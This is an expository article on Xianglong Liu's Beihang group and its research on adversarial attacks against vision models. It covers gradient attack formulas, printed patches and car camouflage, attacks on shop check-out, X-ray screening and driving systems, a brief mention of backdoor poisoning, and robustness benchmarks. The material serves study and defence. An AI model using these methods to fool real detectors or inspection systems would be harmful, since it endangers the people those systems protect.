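# Xianglong Liu's work on adversarial robustness and the evaluation of trustworthy AI

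## Xianglong Liu, the Beihang group and the problem of adversarial examples

Xianglong Liu (刘祥龙) is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing whose group studies how AI systems fail under deliberate or natural disturbance, and how to measure those failures. Most of the work concerns computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises things such as traffic signs, faces and vehicles in images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a neural network with high accuracy on ordinary photographs can misclassify the same photographs after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They are a serious problem for vision systems in cars or security cameras, because the usual test score does not measure how vulnerable a network is to them. Liu's group has built adversarial attacks, compared the networks that resist them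 and written software for testing AI models. More recently it has studied the same questions in models that handle text as well as images.

Liu's Beihang page lists Liu as a professor in the School of Computer Science and Engineering, a vice dean (without naming the school), and deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Complex and Critical Software Environment, a research centre designated and funded by the Chinese government. Liu took a bachelor's degree and a doctorate under Wei Li, a senior computer scientist at Beihang, and spent part of the doctorate at Columbia University with Shih-Fu Chang, who works on image search. The biography in Liu's lecture slides (Liu, 2021) includes the China Computer Federation's 2015 award for an outstanding doctoral dissertation, a place in the 2019 Beijing Nova Program and a grant from the Excellent Young Scientists Fund of China's national science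 foundation. By then Liu had written more than 60 papers for leading conferences and journals.

The name is common enough to cause mistakes. The standard bibliography of computer science, dblp, lists the Beihang researcher as *Xianglong Liu 0001* and has seven entries for other people with the same name, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

### The group

Aishan Liu, an associate professor at Beihang who works on adversarial examples, AI testing and fairness, leads much of the robustness research. Aishan Liu finished a doctorate there in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu, with periods at Berkeley and the University of Sydney. In the 2021 slides, Xianglong Liu presented three of the group's own physical-world attacks, which change a real object or scene rather than the image file. Aishan Liu was first author of two and Jiakai Wang of the third.

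Wang was then a doctoral student too. Beihang University's undated *项目简介* ("Project introduction") for the AISafety testing platform, which the group also calls Chongming, describes the team at an early stage. It lists one faculty member, Liu, who was still an associate professor, and seven students: two doctoral students (Aishan Liu and Wang), three master's students and two undergraduates. The team has grown a good deal since. One of its newer associate professors came from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and works on AI security and fairness testing.

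A second line of work makes neural networks smaller and less computationally demanding, chiefly through quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Its best-known researchers are two of Liu's former doctoral students, Haotong Qin and Ruihao Gong. According to ITBear's *北航青年闪耀WAIC* (2026), a celebratory article on a Chinese technology site, Qin is a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich who is about to join Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and Gong returned to Beihang as an assistant professor after directing research and development at the AI company SenseTime. Each won a "rising star" prize at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Qin in 2024 and Gong in 2025. The prize goes each year to 15 researchers of Chinese origin under 30.

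Liu's 2021 biography puts adversarial attack and quantization, a form of model compression, under one heading, "trustworthy deep learning". Beihang University's research portal lists 2026 papers by Liu on both subjects. Qin co-authored two of them, one on generating physical adversarial examples in real time and the other on correcting the errors that quantization introduces into large language models.

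In spring 2025 Xianglong Liu taught an undergraduate course, Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Security, with Yunhong Wang and Aishan Liu. Aishan Liu had taught a postgraduate course on trustworthy AI the previous autumn. Xianglong Liu also leads a reform of Beihang's course on data structures and programming, where, ITBear reports, a younger colleague is trying out large language models as teaching aids.

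### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. In the standard illustration, which Liu also uses, adding a faint layer of carefully computed noise to a photograph of a panda changes the network's answer to "gibbon", though the picture still looks like the same panda.

Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026) defines adversarial examples by noise that humans cannot perceive, and Liu's lecture starts from the same idea. But Liu also shows a banana that a network labels a toaster once a plainly visible printed sticker lies beside it. To cover both cases, Liu offers a wider definition that requires only that a person can still recognise the altered input. This definition fits real attacks better but is harder to check, because no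 formula can determine whether a person would still recognise the object, as one can for whether a pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount.

For that reason an experiment needs a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's parameters, its internal numbers. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one chosen in advance. Some attacks begin while the network is still being trained. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker adds images with a hidden trigger to the training data, and the finished network behaves normally until it receives an image with that trigger.

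The main limit on attacks on digital images is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. A common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other experiments limit the total size of the change instead, so readers need to know how the change was measured to interpret ε.

Now the attack itself. Let x be the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and developers train a network by adjusting θ to make it small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for the change δ that makes the loss large:

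maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the size of the change. No one can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, does it in a single step. It computes, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

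δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent repeats the idea with smaller steps. After each step, it moves any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit, then recomputes the directions. In 2021 Liu rated it the strongest attack, but a slow one. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead searched for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. A tester can use this to measure how close an image is to the point of failure.

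All of these methods need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate the target, then attacked the substitute to produce examples that often fool the target too. An attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output scores change. When the target returns only a label, an attacker can start with a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and gradually make it more like the original while keeping it misclassified. This last method takes a great many queries.

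### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation for adversarial examples. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of size m and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn. Random noise of the same strength typically moves the total by only about εm√n, because the shifts mostly cancel out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the deliberate change has roughly 388 times the effect of the random one. In the demonstration that Liu's slides reproduce, this method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits from 1.6% to 99%.

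Deep networks are not linear, so the explanation holds only as far as they behave as if they were. Yan Luo and colleagues tested several image networks and found roughly linear behaviour in the regions that contain a recognised object, but not necessarily elsewhere. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data instead. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot make sense of and a small change can destroy. Networks learn these patterns because they help predict the label. If that is right, adversarial examples cannot simply be patched, and a robust network has to give up some information that helps it on ordinary images. It would then probably be somewhat less accurate on those images.

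### Training against attacks, and keeping score

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote it as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The average runs over the training images. In practice, the developer takes a batch of them, runs projected gradient descent against the current network, and updates the parameters on the altered images. The developer then computes new attacks for the next batch, since the old ones no longer fit the changed network. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Madry and colleagues also found that a network with too little capacity may fail to learn from strong attacks at all. Using a single attack step takes less computation,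 but Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that the network may then learn to make the one-step attack weak without becoming much harder to fool by other means.

The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack, and still classifies 450 of those 800 correctly after they are attacked. Its robust accuracy is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The attack success rate usually counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so here it is 350 out of 800, or 43.75%.

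The different denominators matter when comparing models. Suppose a second model gets only 600 images right before the attack and still gets 450 of them right afterwards. Its robust accuracy is also 45%, but the attack success rate against it is 150 out of 600, or 25%. Judged by that rate alone, it looks much safer than the first model, but the rate is lower only because the second model got more images wrong before the attack. Readers therefore need the clean accuracy as well as the attack success rate.

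Robust accuracy also depends on how strong the attack was. A weak attack misses images that a stronger one would cause the model to misclassify, so the figure is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst change within the budget. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined defences that seemed to work and found that many of them only hid or scrambled the gradient that attackers rely on. Those defences failed once the three adapted their attacks. Adversarial training did not have this flaw, which is a large part of why it became the baseline for later work.

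### What Liu has said about AI safety

Liu has said little in public about AI safety outside technical papers, and the July 2021 lecture is the main exception. Liu may well have given talks in Chinese since then, but no interview, signed appeal or essay by Liu on the subject is easy to find.

In the lecture, Liu uses "safety" to mean the reliability of AI systems that people already use. Liu writes that adversarial examples "are now threatening the safety and security of AI applications" in the physical world, and considers attacks there more dangerous than attacks on image files. The closing slides cover threats throughout a model's life, from poisoned training data to theft of the finished model. Liu focuses mostly on two remedies, a better understanding of how neural networks work internally and better evaluation. Liu expects the first to help engineers monitor systems and trace their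 faults, and says evaluation makes AI applications "more controllable, credible and reliable". About a hundred slides earlier, Liu uses similar wording to describe Chinese national strategy, which stresses "secure, controllable, and reliable AI". Liu also mentions American and European frameworks for trustworthy AI and a 2019 American research programme on defending AI against deception, but takes no position in the lecture on any of these policies.

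According to Beihang University's project document, the testing platform aims to build quality standards for AI algorithms, tools for locating their defects and an active open-source community around them. Liu headed the team, and these goals fit the lecture reasonably well, but they are the goals of a funded project, not a personal statement of his views.

The lecture does not discuss extreme risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, or what governments should require or forbid. One slide includes the phrases "Ethics Specification of AI Techniques" and "Human-machine Boundary of AI Society", without elaboration. The lecture predates ChatGPT by more than a year, and Liu's views may have changed since. The group's later papers on attacking language and image models do not reveal those views, since people with very different opinions about the long-term dangers of AI publish this kind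 of attack.

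## Attacks on vision systems in the physical world

The attacks described so far change the pixels of an image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera in a shop or a car can usually change only the object in front of it, for instance by sticking a printed adversarial patch on it. The picture then depends on many things the attacker cannot control. Turning the object distorts the pattern, distance shrinks it to a few pixels and changing light shifts its colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a computer can calculate, and image compression removes fine detail. Attacks on image files rely on exact pixel values, so any of these changes can make them fail.

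The usual remedy, which Athalye and colleagues developed, is to design the pattern for many conditions at once. Let T be the pattern, c a set of viewing conditions (angle, distance, light) and R(T, c) the picture a camera would then take. With the loss L from the previous section, the attacker solves

maximise over T the average of L(θ, R(T, c), y) over many c

A pattern that works from only one angle scores poorly on this average. A patch also has an advantage over faint noise. Only its area is limited, so the attacker can change the pixels under it as much as they like.

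### Patches and camouflage

The group's first patch attack, *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (2019), targeted self-driving systems. It used a generative adversarial network (two networks trained against each other) to produce patches that look like scrawls. A year later, the group used it as a baseline for the harder task of making one patch that works on almost any object.

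In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Aishan Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked the camera systems that identify goods in shops without cashiers. Products there already carry stickers and tags, so a small patch would not look odd, and theirs covered about 0.4% of the image. They began with textures from images that were hard for the network to classify, since such images lie close to the boundary between two classes. They then trained the patch on artificial images, each designed to produce a very strong response for one class of product. A patch trained on 1,000 of these images reduced the network's accuracy to 6.51%. Achieving the same result with real product photos took about 2,000 of them.

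The patch also worked on products left out of its training, where accuracy was 7.23%, compared with 31.62% under the 2019 method. Its effect varied widely across other networks. Accuracy was 22.24% on ResNet-101, a close relative of the network used to design the patch, but 73.72% on VGG-16, where an older patch method did equally well.

For the physical test, the team used the image recognition of two Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD, in place of a check-out. They photographed four products from five angles and four distances, 80 photos in all. With the printed patch attached, accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. The test covered very few products, and the team reports no comparison with a plain white patch for the photographs, as it does for the digital tests, so an ordinary sticker might have caused some of the errors.

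In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) covered a whole car with camouflage designed to disrupt attention maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a network's score for a given class. They found that different networks have similar maps for the same picture, so a pattern that disrupts one network's map should also disrupt the maps of others, including a black-box target.

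Their attack tries to shrink and break up the "hot" regions of the map by minimising

L_d = (1/K) · Σ G_k / (N − N_k)

Here K is the number of connected hot regions, G_k the total attention in region k, N_k its size in pixels and N the size of the whole map. Suppose a 100-pixel map has one hot region of 20 pixels with a total attention of 10. L_d is then 10/80, or 0.125. If the camouflage splits it into two regions, each with 5 pixels and a total attention of 2, L_d falls to 2/95, or about 0.02.

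Another term in the optimisation is meant to keep the camouflage unremarkable to people. The team started from a picture that someone might paint on a car, such as a smiley face, and penalised departures from it. Because people recognise pictures largely by their outlines, the term penalises a change on an outline 81 times as heavily as the same change elsewhere.

The team tested the camouflage on 3,000 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It then took 144 photographs of a toy car with printed camouflage, using a toy because it lacked funds. The table gives accuracy for the four classifiers and precision for the four detectors, which must also locate the car.

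| Network | Simulator: plain → camouflaged (%) | Toy car: plain → camouflaged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-V3 (classifier) | 74.36 → 39.86 | 58.33 → 31.94 |
| VGG-19 (classifier) | 40.62 → 30.18 | 40.28 → 27.78 |
| ResNet-152 (classifier) | 73.51 → 32.49 | 41.67 → 29.86 |
| DenseNet (classifier) | 71.91 → 55.42 | 46.53 → 34.03 |
| Yolo-V5 (detector) | 92.07 → 72.58 | 100.00 → 92.36 |
| SSD (detector) | 81.54 → 65.81 | 90.28 → 56.25 |
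| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 86.04 → 62.11 | 68.06 → 44.44 |
| Mask R-CNN (detector) | 89.24 → 70.21 | 93.75 → 54.86 |

On average, the classifiers lost 26 points in the simulator and 16 on the toy car, while the detectors lost 20 in the simulator and 26 on the toy car. Simulator results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the physical effect, which they can overstate or understate.

Unfamiliar paint also causes part of the drop in accuracy. In one simulator test, the team removed the attention term, which left the smiley design almost unaltered. ResNet-152's accuracy still fell from 73.51% to 47.87%, well over half the drop caused by the full attack, though the accuracy of VGG-19 and DenseNet rose.

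### Do the attacks look natural?

Wang and colleagues also asked 106 people to score the camouflage for naturalness from 1 to 10. They reported 60.4% for their own design and 43.4% for the runner-up, an earlier method called MeshAdv. But they compared the four attacks only with one another, so their design could score highest and still look strange.

Two years later, several of the same researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested such claims in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They first surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed that their attacks looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those included no experiment to test this.

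They then made 2,688 simulated images of cars, varying the angle, distance, light and background. Some cars had one of five kinds of attack applied, some had ordinary painted decoration, and some were unaltered. They recruited 126 people on campus, with an average age of 22. Participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each image.

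Unaltered cars received an average rating of 3.93, while the best attack, MeshAdv, averaged only 2.77. Because MeshAdv came first, the 2021 ranking was not confirmed either. Dual Attention Suppression is meant to avoid drawing people's attention, but Li and colleagues found that it had no distinctive effect on where participants looked. Participants generally gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle.

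A favourable angle, distance or light could raise the naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%, while replacing the smiley with a picture of a cat raised those for Dual Attention Suppression by 5.04%. Viewing conditions could also change which of two attacks was rated more natural. A few well-chosen photographs can therefore make an attack seem much more natural than it usually is.

Because collecting ratings is slow, the team also trained a network to predict them. On simulated images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order. On 504 real photographs, the correlation was only 0.43. That may be good enough for comparing designs in a simulator, but I would not use it to decide whether a real pattern would escape notice. The human ratings have limits too, since students asked to judge naturalness on a screen may notice more than a passer-by would.

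### Patches that help recognition

The same methods can also be used for defence. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) designed printed frames that go around a traffic sign and help a network recognise it. Each frame contains patterns that the network strongly associates with that sign. Existing systems would not need retraining.

The physical test used three signs on a campus, each photographed under ordinary conditions, with simulated snow, with changed brightness and with an adversarial patch. A network classified 51 of 108 photos correctly without a frame and 75 with one, a gain of 22 percentage points. The paper's headline figure for this test, an average improvement of 26.86%, matches the margin over a rival method that did worse than using no frame (46 of 108).

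A frame designed for one network can make another less accurate. In digital tests, a frame designed for ResNet-50 reduced VGG-16's accuracy on otherwise unaltered images from 92.67% to 72.44%. Designing the frame for four networks together solved this problem for those four. Whoever puts up the frame must also already know what the sign means, so the method suits fixed road signs much better than pedestrians or other cars.

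### An agent that moves

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Aishan Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks on embodied agents, which are programs that move through an environment and act in it. The agents start somewhere in a simulated house and must answer a question, such as which room contains the chessboard. Unlike a single-image classifier, an embodied agent collects many views before it answers, so spoiling one view may achieve nothing because the others still contain the answer. A nearby sofa may also be a better clue to the room than the chessboard.

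The team therefore estimated how much each recent view contributed to the answer, picked the three most important and altered the surface textures of the objects in them. Accuracy fell from 50.23% to 6.17% on questions that began ten steps from the target, and from 39.94% to 3.42% on those that began fifty steps away. An earlier attack designed for static scenes reduced accuracy on the ten-step questions to 16.07%. The altered rooms also misled agents that received a different question about the same object or started from another place.

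To compute the textures, the team had to replace the simulator's graphics software with a version that supplies gradients. The attack became weaker when the team rendered the same altered rooms in the original software. A real house would differ far more from the simulation, and the team did not test a physical robot. Adversarial training helped somewhat, raising accuracy under attack from 5.67% to 23.56% on a set of only 110 questions.

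### X-ray inspection

In *X-Adv*, Aishan Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on the software that helps inspectors find prohibited items in luggage scans. They considered both white-box attackers and black-box attackers, who must prepare the attack on a substitute model. Their main aim was to make the detector give wrong labels, but they also examined the harder aim of hiding an item completely. They report successful attacks on several detectors and, in a physical test, on a commercial inspection system. They also released a dataset of 5,587 X-ray images, 840 of them adversarial.

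If attacks developed on a substitute model also work on the real detector, keeping the detector's design secret is not enough protection. Operators can test a detector with adversarial images before relying on it. They also have good reason to keep people examining the scans even when the software raises no alarm.

### Driving systems in 2026

All these results are from 2023 or earlier. Since then, researchers have built attacks that adapt to their surroundings, and many driving systems now use models that combine images with language.

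*DynamicPAE* (2024), which Qin co-authored with Liu, generates new physical attack patterns in real time from what the attacker can observe, whereas a printed pattern stays the same when the scene changes. The generated patterns reduced average precision, a standard score for object detectors, by 58.8% on average, about 2.07 times the effect of the best fixed patterns. An attacker would presumably need a screen to show the changing pattern, and a screen is harder to disguise than a sticker.

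Researchers can also change the traffic rather than the appearance of objects. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is about generating dangerous traffic situations to test self-driving vehicles.

LanEvil++, a benchmark from July 2026, tests the effects of ordinary road features rather than deliberate attacks. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14 features that can mislead lane detection, including shadows, reflections, tyre marks and repaired cracks. They built 94 scenes in CARLA and produced 90,292 images. The accuracy of seven conventional lane detectors fell by an average of 5.27 percentage points. The loss was 2.51 points at the mildest of five severity levels and 19.07 at the worst.

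Shadows reduced the conventional detectors' performance the most, by 7.20 points. Four models that combine images with language lost only 0.56 points to shadows, as measured by scores ChatGPT gave their answers. Those models lost the most, 3.51 points, when traffic blocked the view of the lane. The two scales are not comparable, so these figures cannot be used to determine which kind of system is safer.

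Zhang and colleagues also tested how such systems steer, counting a failure when the vehicle drifted more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the simulator, LMDrive, a driving model that uses language, had a failure rate of 77.5% with the illusions and 11.25% without them. The team then ran two small vehicles on a tabletop track. The one with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The other, which used models combining images with language, completed 23 of 40 without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

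Their proposed defence for conventional detectors takes regions that received the wrong amount of attention in difficult images and pastes them into training images. It raised accuracy by 4.23% on average.

### Do small tests overstate the danger?

These experiments differ considerably from a real car driving on a real road. The first tabletop vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose only between left, right and straight on, twice a second. The second failed almost half its runs even without an illusion. A car also photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, and may have other sensors, so one error need not cause an accident. In 2021 Wang and colleagues named a real vehicle as their next step, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still list tests on more production-level vehicles as future work.

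LanEvil++ defends simulation as cheap, safe, repeatable and close enough to reality to be useful. As evidence, it reports testing a lane detector trained only on simulated images on three sets of real ones. The detector scored about 5 to 7 points lower than versions trained on real images. The gap is fairly small, but the test measured ordinary lane detection, not how much harm an illusion causes.

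I think these experiments show convincingly that the failures are possible, but they give little evidence of how often the failures would cause harm. They could also understate the danger, because most detectors in the toy-car tests did worse than they had in the simulator, and tests with fixed prints leave out attackers who can adapt their patterns.

### Should researchers publish attacks?

Published attacks can also help criminals. The group usually answers that attacks expose weaknesses and help engineers build stronger models. Aishan Liu and colleagues hope the X-ray work will "draw more attention to the potential threats", and *DynamicPAE* describes physical adversarial examples as "whistle-blowers" for real-world risks.

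This answer is most convincing when a defence comes with the attack, as it did for the embodied agents. It is weaker for services already in use. The check-out paper reports successful attacks on Taobao and JD but does not mention warning either company. The group also posted code for the car camouflage, the embodied-agent attack and the X-ray attack. Other researchers can use the code to check the results and develop defences, but it also saves attackers much of the work. Zhang and colleagues posted only part of the LanEvil++ dataset and ask people to email them for access, although its shadows and tyre marks are much less useful to an attacker.

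## What makes a neural network robust: RobustART and related studies

Attacks like these show that a network can fail, but not why one network fails less often than another. Architecture, the way a network arranges its layers, may be part of the reason. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image and combine nearby pixels. Transformers cut the image into patches and use attention, which lets each patch draw information from any other. MLP-Mixers also work on patches, but mix them with fixed layers instead of attention.

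By 2021 researchers disagreed about whether Transformers were more robust than CNNs. Mahmood and colleagues had found them equally vulnerable to white-box attacks, while Shao and colleagues had found Transformers more robust. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) attributed the disagreement to unequal training and incomplete tests. Researchers usually trained Transformers with heavy data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) that they did not use for CNNs, so a comparison could mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture. In the team's experiments, augmentation usually made networks less robust to attacks but more robust to corruptions such as blur and fog. One method, AugMix, raised an MLP-Mixer's score on corrupted images from 26.6 to 40.3.

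### One recipe for 49 networks

The team, with Xianglong Liu as a corresponding author, trained 49 human-designed architectures on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which cover 1,000 classes. They trained each network for up to 100 passes through the images, using the same simple augmentation.

The alignment was incomplete because CNNs used the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) SGD, while Transformers and Mixers used AdamW, since SGD made their training fail. Switching to AdamW nearly doubled the robustness of MobileNetV3, a small CNN, to one attack, from 11.4% to 21.6%, but usually made the larger ResNet and RegNetX less robust to every kind of noise. Using AdamW for every model would probably have widened the Transformers' lead over those larger CNNs under attack and narrowed the CNNs' lead on other noise.

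The study also covered more than 1,200 networks from neural architecture search, in which a program picks smaller networks out of one large trained network. The team used half of them to study size and the rest to vary one feature at a time. A deeper final stage and larger filters improved robustness to attacks, while larger input images reduced it. The team also tried 11 training techniques on a few architectures each. The whole project took about 20 GPU-years of computation.

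Tang and colleagues tested adversarial, natural and system noise. For adversarial noise, they used nine attacks at three strengths. They used four datasets for natural noise, which comes from the world. One of these, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as snow and motion blur, at five severities. Another, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. System noise comes from slight differences in how programs decode and resize images, so a developer who trains a network with one image library and runs it with another unintentionally changes the pixels.

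### Different noise, different winners

The table lists the top three architectures in several of the tests. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | WideResNet-101 (CNN) | RegNetX-6400M (CNN) |
| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S (Transformer) | ViT-B/32 (Transformer) | DeiT-B (Transformer) |
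| All attacks combined | ViT-B/32 (Transformer) | ViTAE-S (Transformer) | DeiT-B (Transformer) |
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | WideResNet-101 (CNN) | ResNet-152 (CNN) |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | Swin-B (Transformer) | ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | Swin-S (Transformer) |
| System noise | EfficientNet-B4 (CNN) | DenseNet-201 (CNN) | ResNeXt-50 (CNN) |

Among networks of similar size, the team ranked Transformers most robust to attacks, followed by Mixers and then CNNs. For natural and system noise, it ranked CNNs first, followed by Transformers and then Mixers.

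With all attacks combined at their smallest budgets, the Transformer ViT-B/16 scored 22.3%, Mixer-B/16 19.9% and WideResNet-101 9.6%. These scores count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 66.7%, so its robust accuracy over all images was about 15%, still higher than WideResNet-101's, which was at most 9.6%. On ImageNet-C, however, the convolutional ResNet-50 scored 41.4, ahead of ViT-B/16 at 30.0 and Mixer-B/16 at 26.6.

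The Transformers' lead is less impressive than it sounds, because without adversarial training ViT-B/16 had almost no robustness to attacks of realistic size. In the smallest attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately, the limit was half a step on the scale from 0 to 255, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. At the middle budgets, where that limit was two steps, ViT-B/16 scored 0.06%.

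A single robustness score would hide most of these differences. The ranking of models changes even with the type and strength of the attack. DeiT, a Transformer, was more robust than ResNeXt when each colour value could change by half a step, but less robust at two steps. ViT did better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under the weaker fast gradient sign method. Swin, a Transformer that applies attention within small windows, behaved more like a CNN. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't determine robustness either. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same size and accuracy on ordinary images, but scored 9.6% and 4.1% under the combined attacks.

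Adversarial training also affected the families differently. It cut ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%. When the team mixed clean and attacked images equally, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose to 70.0%. Its score under the smallest attacks rose to 51.7% and its ImageNet-C score to 42.3. Tang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes Transformers and Mixers more robust to every kind of noise.

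### An independent benchmark

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Chang Liu, Dong and colleagues tested 55 models on ImageNet. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, includes top-performing models, each trained with its own recipe. They criticised RobustART for using a shared training recipe that produced weaker networks and for leaving out the best models of the time.

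Among models without adversarial training, ViT again resisted large perturbations best, while Swin's accuracy fell quickly. For natural noise, the order was the opposite of RobustART's. ResNet-50 scored 23.3 on ImageNet-C, and a ViT of the same base size as before scored 34.3. The two studies' ResNet-50s had nearly the same clean accuracy, but this ViT reached 75.8%, about nine points more than RobustART's. The shared recipe had evidently held ViT back, which probably explains part of its apparent weakness to natural noise.

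ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, further blurs the line between the families by borrowing design features from Transformers. Its base version averaged 49.3% across ten natural-image tests, three of them on ordinary photographs, against 46.7% for Swin and 35.8% for ViT. After adversarial training, the models were tested on 1,000 images with AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by at most four steps. The largest Swin had a robust accuracy of 62.3%, the largest ConvNeXt 60.1%, a difference of 22 images, and ResNet-50 34.1%. The Swin and ConvNeXt results were records in 2023, and by then a design's age seemed to matter more than whether it was a CNN or a Transformer.

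Chang Liu and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised the base ViT's average on the natural-image tests from 35.8% to 39.1% but lowered Swin's from 46.7% to 42.0%. RobustART's conclusion about Transformers, which rested mainly on ViT-B/16, now looks too broad.

They plotted accuracy across a range of perturbation budgets to avoid depending on one. Two models can change rank as the budget grows, which a single figure would miss. One ResNet-152, trained against very large perturbations, was less accurate than another when each colour value could change by up to four steps (41.0% against 46.7%), but more accurate at eight.

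### Attacks that training left out

Robust generalization is how well robustness learned in training carries over to new inputs and to attacks not used in training. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Aishan Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022; CVPR 2023) compared it across 20 architectures, all trained with the AdamW optimizer.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. The team trained each network against projected gradient descent, which could change each colour value by at most eight levels (an ℓ∞ limit). It then added attacks with an ℓ1 limit, which applies to the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and an ℓ2 limit, which applies to the square root of the sum of their squares. Both let an attacker concentrate large changes on a few pixels. The table shows percentage accuracy for eight of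 the networks after adversarial training. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly under every attack, including AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVTv2 (Transformer) | 75.99 | 46.48 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet (attention and convolution) | 77.73 | 48.27 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
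| ViT (Transformer) | 78.76 | 46.02 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| MLP-Mixer | 62.86 | 38.93 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 |
| VGG (CNN) | 84.30 | 50.87 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| WideResNet (CNN) | 89.54 | 55.17 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| ResNet (CNN) | 87.92 | 54.18 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| CvT (attention and convolution) | 73.76 | 41.36 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

WideResNet did best against the attack it had trained on, but lost more than half that accuracy under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. PVTv2 lost much less. The team concluded that CNNs tend to overfit to the training attack. But attention alone does not guarantee robustness, since CvT came last of the 20 models. On ImageNet the gap was smaller, with ViT at 24.77% accuracy under all attacks and ResNet at 20.08%.

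### The argument from sparsity

Aishan Liu and colleagues explain the Transformers' advantage by weight sparsity, meaning that many of a network's weights are zero or close to it. Their argument starts from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions F can fit random labels. Take n training images and toss a coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Find the function f in F whose outputs best match the coins, and average over many sets of tosses:

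R(F) = (1/n) · average over σ of [ max over f in F of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If the class contains a matching function for almost any set of tosses, it is flexible enough to memorise the training data. Good training results are then weak evidence of good results on new images.

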